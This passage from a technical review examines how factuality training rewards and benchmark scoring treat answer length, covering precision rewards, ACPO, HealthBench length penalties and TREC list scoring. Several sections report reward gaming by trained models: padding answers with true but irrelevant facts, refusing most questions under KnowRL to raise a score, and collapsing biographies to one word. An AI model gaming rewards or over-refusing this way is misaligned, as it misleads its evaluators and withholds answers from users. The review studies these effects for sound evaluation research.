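The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote less after training. On LongFact, the share of answers with no errors rose from 38.0% to 74.7%, and the accuracy of individual claims rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, but the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 11.2. Errors therefore fell from 2.3 to 0.4 per answer, and correct claims fell from 20.3 to 10.8. When the model also had to summarize its reasoning for the checker, its answers had about 14.3 correct claims and still only 0.4 errors, so the stricter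 reward didn't require answers to be quite so short.

The results on biographies are harder to interpret because an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. The share of error-free responses rose from 5% to 44%, but the trained models declined about 30% of the requests, so refusals could account for most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tried three ways to stop answers from shrinking and found that each had drawbacks.

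### Adding terms for detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined precision with rewards for detail and relevance. If an answer has $T$ claims, of which $F$ are supported, its reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control how much detail and relevance count.

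They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of this reward, after a first stage in which it imitated answers chosen for their precision. The table averages results over six benchmarks. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
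| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 and, surprisingly, didn't shorten the answers. One likely reason is the $+1$ in the reward's denominator, which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya and colleagues point out that it makes a longer answer score higher at the same precision. For example, an answer with one claim, which is correct, earns 0.50, while an answer with 30 claims, all correct, earns 0.97.

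The loss of detail appeared in the first stage of training instead. For each question, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. That raised average precision to 55.9% but lowered the number of supported claims to 17.5.

Training on precision plus the detail reward gave the highest precision and one of the highest counts of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated these answers lowest. The model had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes included a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, followed by a long list of facts about immigration law. Adding true but irrelevant facts lowers neither precision nor the number of correct facts.

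The relevance reward reduced this problem, but a large weight on detail brought it back. Compared with rewarding only precision and relevance, raising the detail weight $\lambda$ to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims and 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the added claims were therefore supported, roughly the same share as for the rest. GPT-4o's preference still fell by almost 9 points, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the decline in quality.

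Rubric-based rewards can have a similar problem. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) notes that an answer can satisfy most of a rubric and still contain a lot of low-quality material. It adds a precision term that counts a part of the answer only if it is correct and necessary, so true but irrelevant facts lower the score. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) tests a reward that gives equal weight to having no unsupported content and to covering a checklist. Under that reward, a complete answer with one unsupported claim scores 0.5, the same as an error-free answer that covers nothing on the checklist.

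### Does training for brevity make answers more accurate?

If precision rewards shorten answers, training directly for short answers might give the same accuracy. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* while developing a method called ACPO.

ACPO scores answers without an outside fact-checker. It samples 30 answers to a question from the same model and groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains a point for each sentence that has a match and loses a point for each one that doesn't. Training then makes the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Unlike in the reinforcement learning above, the answers come from a fixed set collected before training.

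Under this fixed penalty, adding a sentence raises the expected reward if the sentence is more likely than not to have a match. Without the penalty, any chance of a match is enough. The table shows what happened to biographies by Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. The last two columns are estimates from the average precision and number of claims.

| Training | Precision | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
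|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 85.3 | 37 | 49 |
| ACPO | 51.8% | 67.1 | 35 | 32 |
| ACPO without the penalty | 46.9% | 99.7 | 47 | 53 |
| Always prefer the longest answer | 41.3% | 97.6 | 40 | 57 |
| Always prefer the shortest answer | 42.8% | 10.6 | 5 | 6 |

Removing the penalty led to much longer biographies, as expected. They had about 12 more supported facts than ACPO's but also 21 more unsupported ones, and their precision was lower. Which version is better depends on how harmful errors are.

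Preferring the shortest answer cut the number of claims by 88% but left precision unchanged. ACPO removed far fewer claims, but nearly all of the net reduction was in unsupported ones. This is good evidence that ACPO's gain came from choosing better content, not just from brevity.

The result for the shortest answers is odd, though, because earlier facts in a biography are usually more accurate. FActScore's default penalty for answers with fewer than ten facts may partly explain it. These biographies averaged 10.6 facts, so many probably had fewer than ten. If the evaluation kept the penalty on, their true precision may have been higher than their scores.

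With the same training score, ACPO also lengthened one model's answers and shortened another's. Llama 3 8B's biographies grew from 61 claims to 68, while precision rose from 55.9% to 58.0%. Sentences without a match were less common in Llama's answers than in Phi-3's, so a longer answer was less likely to lose points.

### Do the gains hold up in independent tests?

When Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, none did significantly better than the starting model, with two exceptions on long answers. These results don't show whether the original methods work, because some of the runs used much less training than the published versions. For example, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* got about a tenth of its published training. With that method, supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9, while precision rose by only 1.1 points.

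Their tests do show how rewards for short questions can affect a model's behaviour. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, answering earns more than declining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. In several of their runs, the model learned to refuse almost everything. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined most questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because only the questions it answered were counted.

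Another method, FAITH, trains models on questions with short answers. A response earns the reward if it appears within the reference answer, so one correct word can be enough. When Amatya and colleagues asked the trained model for biographies, its answers shrank to a single word.

### Fixing the number of answers in advance

Another approach is to fix the list size before training. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a set number of different answers, usually three. The reward is the number of correct answers, with a separate penalty for repeats. This is recall without dividing by the key size, but the model can't raise it by adding items because the list length is fixed.

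The fixed list size works best when it matches the number of correct answers. The table shows the best possible scores for a model that must give three answers.

| Correct answers in the key | Best precision | Best recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Requiring exactly three answers prevents the model from gaining reward by changing its list size, but it also prevents the model from matching the list to the number of correct answers. When a question has only one correct answer, even a model that can produce it must add two wrong ones, and when there are ten, the model must leave out seven that it may be able to produce.

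Puri and colleagues tested the method on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. Their model gave an average of 0.79 correct diagnoses per list of three. A model trained to give one answer, then asked for three at test time, averaged 0.67. Both models gave three different diagnoses nearly every time, so training on sets of answers increased the number of correct diagnoses while list size stayed almost the same.

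The first diagnosis from the model trained on sets was correct in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for the model trained and tested on single answers. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so putting the best one first doesn't increase it. On programming problems, however, the first answer was more accurate after training on sets, at 49% compared with 29%.

When Puri and colleagues raised the fixed set size from two to five, the sets contained more correct diagnoses. A larger set makes sense for cases with many plausible diagnoses, but if a question has only one right answer, a list of five would contain at least four wrong ones.

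In a second version of the method, the model gives a confidence with each answer and is penalized by the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each. A user could then drop answers below a chosen confidence, which would let the list size vary again.

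This would work better on some questions than others. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was only 0.04 for the medical cases, but 0.21 for trivia questions with some of the necessary evidence removed. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as if one of its answers had to be right, although the correct answer was on the list only 27% of the time. A confidence cutoff that worked for the diagnoses would therefore leave too many wrong answers on the trivia lists.

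## How can correctness be compared fairly across different lengths?

A longer answer can score higher because it covers more of what the question asks for, which deserves credit, or because the grader favours long answers regardless of content, which is a bias. An evaluator needs to know how much each contributes to the score before correcting for length, because a correction that removes the bias can also remove deserved credit.

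### When is length a bias?

The most direct test is to make an answer longer without making it better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment of roughly this kind by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues. Some language-model judges still gave long medical answers high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. The answers could not have addressed those questions, so the scores must have reflected something else, such as length.

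Most evidence is less direct. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The same models scored the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers to each question. Among answers to the same question, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared in the judge's list.

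The researchers didn't change the length of any answer, so this is only an association. One of the five criteria is completeness, and longer answers ought to do better on it. The judges also had no answer key, which made it harder for them to tell useful detail from padding. Doctors hadn't finished their own review of the answers, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the long ones too.

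Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a similar association but concluded that length itself earned no marks. Lin gave 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. All six configurations then graded every answer, using the official answer or marking criteria where the exam board had published them. Within a question, longer answers usually scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every grader, where 1 would mean that ranking by length and ranking by score gave the same order.

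Graders did not appear to reward length. Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, but their average scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Luna's score also rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed. At high effort, Luna's answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's with fewer than half as many characters.

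Lin argues that, within a question, answers covering more of the marking criteria tend to be both longer and better. On this account, Sonnet's style uses more characters to cover the same criteria, and the extra characters don't raise its scores. This is plausible, but a comparison of two model families can't prove it. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse in content, a small bonus for length could have cancelled the difference. Grading padded copies of Luna's answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

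Lin's graders seem less swayed by length than the medical judges, possibly because they had official answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed marking criteria but kept any official answer, and the grades hardly changed. When Lin also removed the official answers, the same responses scored 0.074 higher and the graders agreed with each other much less. Lin doesn't report whether longer responses gained the most, so we can't tell whether removing the official answers created a bias towards length.

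A strict score can also weaken the association between length and score. For *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models describe detailed images and gave a description zero if it failed any of about four essential checks. The correlation between word count and score was −0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.17 for Kimi K2.6. They conclude that their benchmark rewards precision over verbosity. However, these correlations were calculated across different images. A crowded image needs a longer description and is harder to describe correctly, which could hide a benefit from writing more about any one image.

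### Why subtracting length can remove deserved credit

Adjusting a score to remove every difference associated with length can also remove real gains in correct answers. Method A, which has 12 candidates, has a recall of 0.35 with four items and 0.57 with eight, a gain of 0.055 per item. If an evaluator treats that gain as the effect of length and subtracts 0.055 for each item beyond four, the eight-item list's adjusted recall is also 0.35, although it should contain 2.2 more correct answers than the four-item list.

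Recall rose here because the longer list included more items from the answer key, not because a grader was biased. The subtraction removed that gain. List size affects recall through the correct items it adds, so holding list size constant also removes their contribution.

Whether the subtraction is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The adjusted recall of 0.35 is a good estimate of how Method A would do if it gave only four items, so it is useful for comparing Method A with Method B, whose four items have a recall of 0.37. It is a poor guide to which list to use, because Method A's readers get all eight items.

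Method A's precision falls from 0.88 with four items to 0.71 with eight. Adding the difference back to the eight-item score would show how precise the first four items are, but a reader of the full list would still have to deal with an average of 2.3 wrong items.

### Fixing the number of items in advance

An evaluator can avoid the problem by setting the list size in the question. NIST did this in 2001 in the question-answering track of TREC, its series of evaluations for search systems. According to NIST's *List Task* (2002), each question gave a target number of items, as in "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?", and a system could return at most that many. If a system returns nine titles and $c$ of them are correct, its precision and the share of the target it finds are both $c/9$, so it can't raise one at the expense of the other.

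The target was only a maximum, though, so a system could still return two titles it was sure of and get perfect precision. To prevent that, the evaluator has to divide the number of correct titles by nine, no matter how many titles the system returns. A missing title then lowers the score as much as a wrong one.

A fixed list size also assumes that the person asking knows how many answers to request. That works for nine novels by a writer who published more than nine, but not for which countries had a measles outbreak last year, because the number of countries is part of what the person wants to find out. A fixed size also doesn't test whether a model stops at the right point.

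TREC soon dropped the targets. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes list questions that asked for every correct answer in a collection of news articles, scored by average F1 under the same rules as in 2003. The 55 questions had from 2 to 41 known answers, with an average of 8.8. Each system again chose its own list size, so it could raise its F1 by including some doubtful items.

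In these evaluations, a human assessor judged every item that the systems returned, and NIST built the answer key from all the correct ones, plus those the assessor had found while writing the question. This avoided one disadvantage for long lists, since an obscure correct answer couldn't count as wrong just because nobody had thought of it beforehand. But the method requires people to judge the answers of every new system, which is why most current benchmarks fix the key in advance.

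### Cutting lists to the same size

In a matched-size comparison, each system writes lists of any length. For each question, the evaluator then cuts the longer list to the length of the shorter one, keeping the items at the top. The cut has to be made separately for each question. If Method B gave one item on one question and seven on another, cutting Method A's lists to four items each would match Method B's average list size but not the size of either list.

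The method depends on each list having its most reliable items first. If Method A's list of 12 is ordered this way, cutting it to four leaves 3.5 correct items on average. If the 12 items are in random order, the first four contain only 2.2 correct items on average. Method B's 3.73 correct items would then look far better, mainly because the cut removed many of Method A's best answers.

Cutting a randomly ordered list leaves its expected precision unchanged, so comparing such lists at matched sizes only compares their precision, with some added noise. Some lists have little or no meaningful order. TREC's lists were unordered by definition, an agent may return documents in the order it read them, and Llama 2 put its more likely answers first only somewhat more often than chance. An evaluator can ask each model to rank its items or state its confidence in each one, but should then check that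 items near the top are correct more often than those further down. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures how well each model ranks its items.

Cutting lists to the same size also limits each comparison to the length of the shorter list. If one system usually gives a single item, the comparison usually covers only each system's first guess.

Prose is harder to cut fairly because people and models plan an answer for its length. The first 100 words of a 500-word biography may cover only the person's childhood, while a 100-word biography has to cover the whole career. The check on Chain-of-Verification had a different problem, because the longer biographies still had several times as many facts as the short ones after being cut to ten sentences. To compare short prose answers, it is usually better to ask for short answers than to trim long ones.

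### Comparing whole precision-recall curves

If every item has a rank or a confidence, an evaluator can calculate precision and recall at each stopping point and compare the methods' precision-recall curves. Method B's lists of four contain 3.73 correct items on average. Method A takes about 4.3 items on average to reach the same number, so at a recall of 0.37, Method A's precision is 0.86 and Method B's is 0.93. Method B is ahead both at that recall and at a list size of four.

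Plotting correctness against list size shows more than a score at one size because the better method can change with size. One method might be better for a reader who wants three safe answers, and another for a reader who wants thirty. An evaluator who reports only one size favors one of these readers, perhaps without noticing.

Each curve still ends where its list ends. Method B's stops at a recall of 0.37 and Method A's at 0.66, so they can be compared only up to 0.37. Summarizing each curve as a single number can hide this limit. A common choice is *average precision*, which adds up the precision at the position of every correct item and divides by the size of the key. Adding an item to the end of a list never lowers average precision, and adding a correct one raises it, so it rewards listing every candidate, just as recall does. Comparing the curves only over the range they share avoids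 this problem.

An evaluator can get curves that cover the same range by asking every system for a long list, with a confidence for each item, and then dropping items below different cutoffs. This assumes that a model puts the same few items at the top whether it is asked for five items or 50. It also assumes that a confidence of 0.7 means about the same thing on every question, which wasn't true of the trained model that was well calibrated on medical diagnoses but overconfident on trivia.

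### Asking for different lengths

Another approach is to run the same questions several times with different instructions about length. This measures each system's scores at several lengths, without guessing what it would have written. The experiment on GPT-4o's biographies specified a word count. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used looser instructions.

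Their benchmark, in Chinese, has 852 scenarios that state a clinical question and 365 built from real laboratory reports. Doctors wrote a rubric for each scenario, and a model's score is the share of the rubric's points that its answers earn. Any answer containing a listed safety-critical error scores zero. On a third of the scenarios, the researchers asked two models to interpret each case under three conditions, which were "concisely but completely", in detail, and with no instruction about length. They then fitted a straight line to each model's three average scores. The last two columns give the slope of that line on a 100-point scale.

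| Model | Median length, concise | Median length, detailed | Points gained per 1,000 characters, stated questions | Points gained per 1,000 characters, laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 506 | 1,905 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 824 | 2,519 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

Scores rose with length in every case. This is stronger evidence than a correlation among answers written without instructions about detail, because the questions and the model stay the same. But asking for more detail changes what a model says as well as how much it says, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their slopes combine both effects. Doctors chose which content earns points, so much of the gain may be deserved.

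The same instruction also produced different lengths from different models. Qwen's concise answers were over 60% longer than DeepSeek's, so comparing the two under the concise prompt wouldn't compare answers of similar length. An evaluator would need to estimate each model's score at a common length from that model's own results. This requires running several prompts on every model, which multiplies the number of answers to generate and check.

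Length is easier to control in list questions, because an evaluator can ask for exactly 5, 10 or 20 items and count the items returned. If a model gives seven items when asked for ten, the shortfall is also informative, since the model may have run out of answers it rates as good enough.

### Adjusting scores with a fitted slope

Because running every prompt on every model is expensive, Zhao, Yang and colleagues averaged the four slopes and applied the result to all ten models in their benchmark. For an answer with score $S$ and length $L$, the adjusted score is

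$$S_{\text{adj}} = \max\bigl(0,\; S - \beta\,(L - L_0)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.0000575 per character, or about 0.058 per 1,000 characters, and $L_0$ is the median length of all the models' ordinary answers, which is 1,151 characters for scenarios with a stated question. A score of 0.50 would drop to about 0.44 for an answer of 2,151 characters and rise to about 0.53 for one of 651 characters. Answers with a safety-critical error stay at zero.

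The adjustment did not change the order of the ten models on the laboratory reports, but it swapped second and third place among these three models on the stated questions.

| Model | Average length | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 1,173 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 2,181 | 0.453 | 0.407 |
| Kimi-K3 | 933 | 0.442 | 0.456 |

(Qwen3.8-Max, with a score of 0.448, was third before the adjustment and after it.)

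The exact slope matters little for comparing Doubao and Kimi, because any slope above about 1 point per 1,000 characters would put Kimi ahead, and the smallest of the four estimates was 4.2. The comparison depends more on whether Doubao deserves credit for the content of its extra 1,250 characters. Its answers earned slightly more of the points that doctors had assigned, so they contained slightly more of what the doctors wanted, but Kimi's contained nearly as much in less than half the space. The adjusted ranking puts Kimi ahead, which might suit a busy doctor, but someone who needs every relevant point might prefer Doubao's answers.

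The choice of slope could change the result of other comparisons. On the stated questions, DeepSeek's slope was nearly twice Qwen's. For an answer of Doubao's average length, the deduction would be 8.2 points with DeepSeek's slope and 4.3 with Qwen's. Nobody measured the slope for Doubao or the other seven untested models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues therefore treat the adjusted scores as a check on how sensitive the ranking is, and say the adjustment doesn't remove the influence of length.

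Using one method's slope to predict another's score carries the same risk for lists. Suppose an evaluator uses Method A's gain of 0.055 recall per item to predict how Method B would do with eight items instead of four. The predicted recall is 0.59, but the actual recall depends on whether Method B has any good candidates left to add.

Recall also doesn't rise in a straight line as lists get longer. Between four and 12 items, Method A's recall rises from 0.35 to 0.66. A straight line between those points predicts 0.51 at eight items, but the actual value is 0.57. An evaluator using that line would conclude that the eight-item list was unusually good for its length, even though the same method produced all three lists. Measuring recall at more lengths would reduce this error but require more runs.

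### Charging for each character

A developer can also publish a fixed charge for length, so that everyone knows in advance what extra text costs. HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians, has such a charge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) sets it at 1.47 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 500 characters above 2,000. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 56.6 and an average length of 2,894 characters, so its adjusted score is

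$$56.6 - 1.47 \times \frac{2894 - 2000}{500} = 56.6 - 2.6 = 54.0$$

GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 2,775 characters, and adjusting for length lowers its score from 40.7 to 38.4. Sol leads by 15.9 points before the adjustment and 15.6 after it, so length explains almost none of its advantage.

The length penalty matters more when scores are close. On the original HealthBench, a penalty of 2.99 points per 500 characters reverses the order of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.5 Instant.

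| Model on HealthBench | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |

OpenAI reports that Luna improved on GPT-5.5 Instant in all its health evaluations. On HealthBench, only the length-adjusted scores improved. Luna's answers earned about the same number of points in 18% fewer characters, which is an improvement for most readers but is different from giving more correct medical content. OpenAI publishes the raw score and average length next to each adjusted score, so readers can see which kind of improvement occurred.

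OpenAI calculated the length penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, so they are also fitted slopes. The penalties range from 0.20 points per 500 characters on HealthBench Consensus to 3.92 on HealthBench Hard. Because they differ about twentyfold even between related tests, a penalty calculated for one benchmark can't simply be applied to another. It is also unclear whether slopes from OpenAI's models fit models from other developers.

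Under HealthBench Professional's length penalty, another 500 characters improves the adjusted score only if it raises the raw score by more than 1.47 points. This discourages padding, but also correct details that few rubrics mention. A false sentence loses no more points than a true one of the same length unless the rubric penalizes the error.

The straight-line adjustment doesn't work for very short answers. A blank answer on HealthBench Hard with a raw score of 0 would gain 15.7 points for being 2,000 characters under the reference length, close to GPT-5.3 Instant's raw score of 17.8. Blank answers are unrealistic, but training a model on the adjusted score could push it towards answers that are too short.

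### Allowing more text for more content

TREC's evaluators faced the same problem two decades earlier with questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?" For a pilot study, NIST's assessors listed the facts that a good definition might include and marked some as vital. This made recall easy to calculate, but precision was still difficult because the assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a system's answer. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees asks how many facts there are in a fragment such as "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". Programs like FActScore now count facts automatically.

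Voorhees estimated precision from answer length. An answer was allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact it contained. Its precision was 1 if it stayed within that allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by its length. An answer with three listed facts in 600 characters therefore had a precision of 300/600, or 0.5.

This is better than a fixed reference length because the permitted length grows with the content. An answer with 30 listed facts could run to 3,000 characters without a penalty, while HealthBench Professional would deduct points from any answer of that length. Vital and minor facts both increased the permitted length, but only vital ones counted towards recall, so a system could briefly include a minor fact without lowering its score.

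The rule's weakness is that it doesn't penalize padding until an answer exceeds its allowance. One system's answer about Reeve contained three listed facts, two of them vital, in about 170 characters. It also included the uninformative fragment "the name attraction", but its precision was still a perfect 1 because the answer was well within its 300-character allowance. The rule also treats false statements and harmless extra words alike.

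To combine the two scores, Voorhees used a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

(This $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the slope above.) With $\beta$ equal to 1, this is ordinary F1. The pilot used 5, which gives recall much more influence. The answer about Reeve had a recall of 2/3 and scores 0.68. If it had used 600 characters for the same facts, its precision would have been 0.5, but its score would have fallen only to 0.66. Its ordinary F1 would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.57.

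The weight therefore determines how much length matters, and changing it reordered the pilot's eight systems. With a weight of 5, the top system averaged 936 characters per answer. In one of the settings that counted precision more heavily, that system dropped to third, and a system averaging 165 characters rose from fourth to first. The system with the longest answers, averaging 1,237 characters, fell from sixth to last.

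The assessors' opinions supported the heavy weight on recall. Before anyone counted facts, they rated each answer as a whole, and they liked the systems averaging 936 and 1,121 characters best and those averaging 85 and 34 least. A correction that removed the whole advantage of length would have made the scores agree less with the assessors they were meant to represent. TREC kept the 100-character allowance in 2003 and 2004, and by 2004 it had lowered the weight on recall to 3.

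### What should an evaluator report?

Every remedy needs an assumption about order, unlisted items or the value of extra text. A report can make those assumptions visible by including the following:

1. The number of items each method gave for each question, with empty lists included.
2. The number of correct and wrong items, since precision, recall and F1 can all be calculated from these and the key size.
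3. Scores at a matched size, with an explanation of how the items were put in order.
4. Results for one or more values of $L$, the cost to the user of a wrong item compared with the benefit of a correct one.

Here are the first three applied to Method A, which gave eight items, and Method B, which gave four.

| | Method A as given | Method B as given | Method A cut to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 8 | 4 | 4 |
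| Correct | 5.70 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| Wrong | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Method A's lead of 0.10 in F1 over Method B comes entirely from giving more items. At four items, Method A trails by 0.03, and its next four items add 0.13. Those extra items do contain 2.2 correct answers that a user might want, along with 1.8 wrong ones.

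Whether they are worth having depends on how much an error matters. The next table gives one point for each correct item and subtracts $L$ points for each wrong one. It also shows how Method A would score if its developer chose the best stopping point for each value of $L$.

| Cost of a wrong item, $L$ | Method A, 8 items | Method A, best stopping point | Method B, 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.55 | 4.55 (8 items) | 3.60 |
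| 1 | 3.40 | 3.60 (6 items) | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.60 (5 items) | 3.19 |
| 3 | −1.20 | 2.00 (4 items) | 2.92 |

Someone choosing films to watch, for whom a wrong title does half as much harm as a right one does good, should use Method A's eight items. A lawyer should use Method B's four if a false citation does three times as much harm as a real one does good. When the harm and good are equal, Method B scores slightly higher than Method A's full list, but Method A would score higher if it stopped at six items. The problem in that case is Method A's stopping rule, which is much easier to change than the information stored in the model.

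Method B might also have more good answers that it didn't give, and the evaluator can find out by asking it for eight items.
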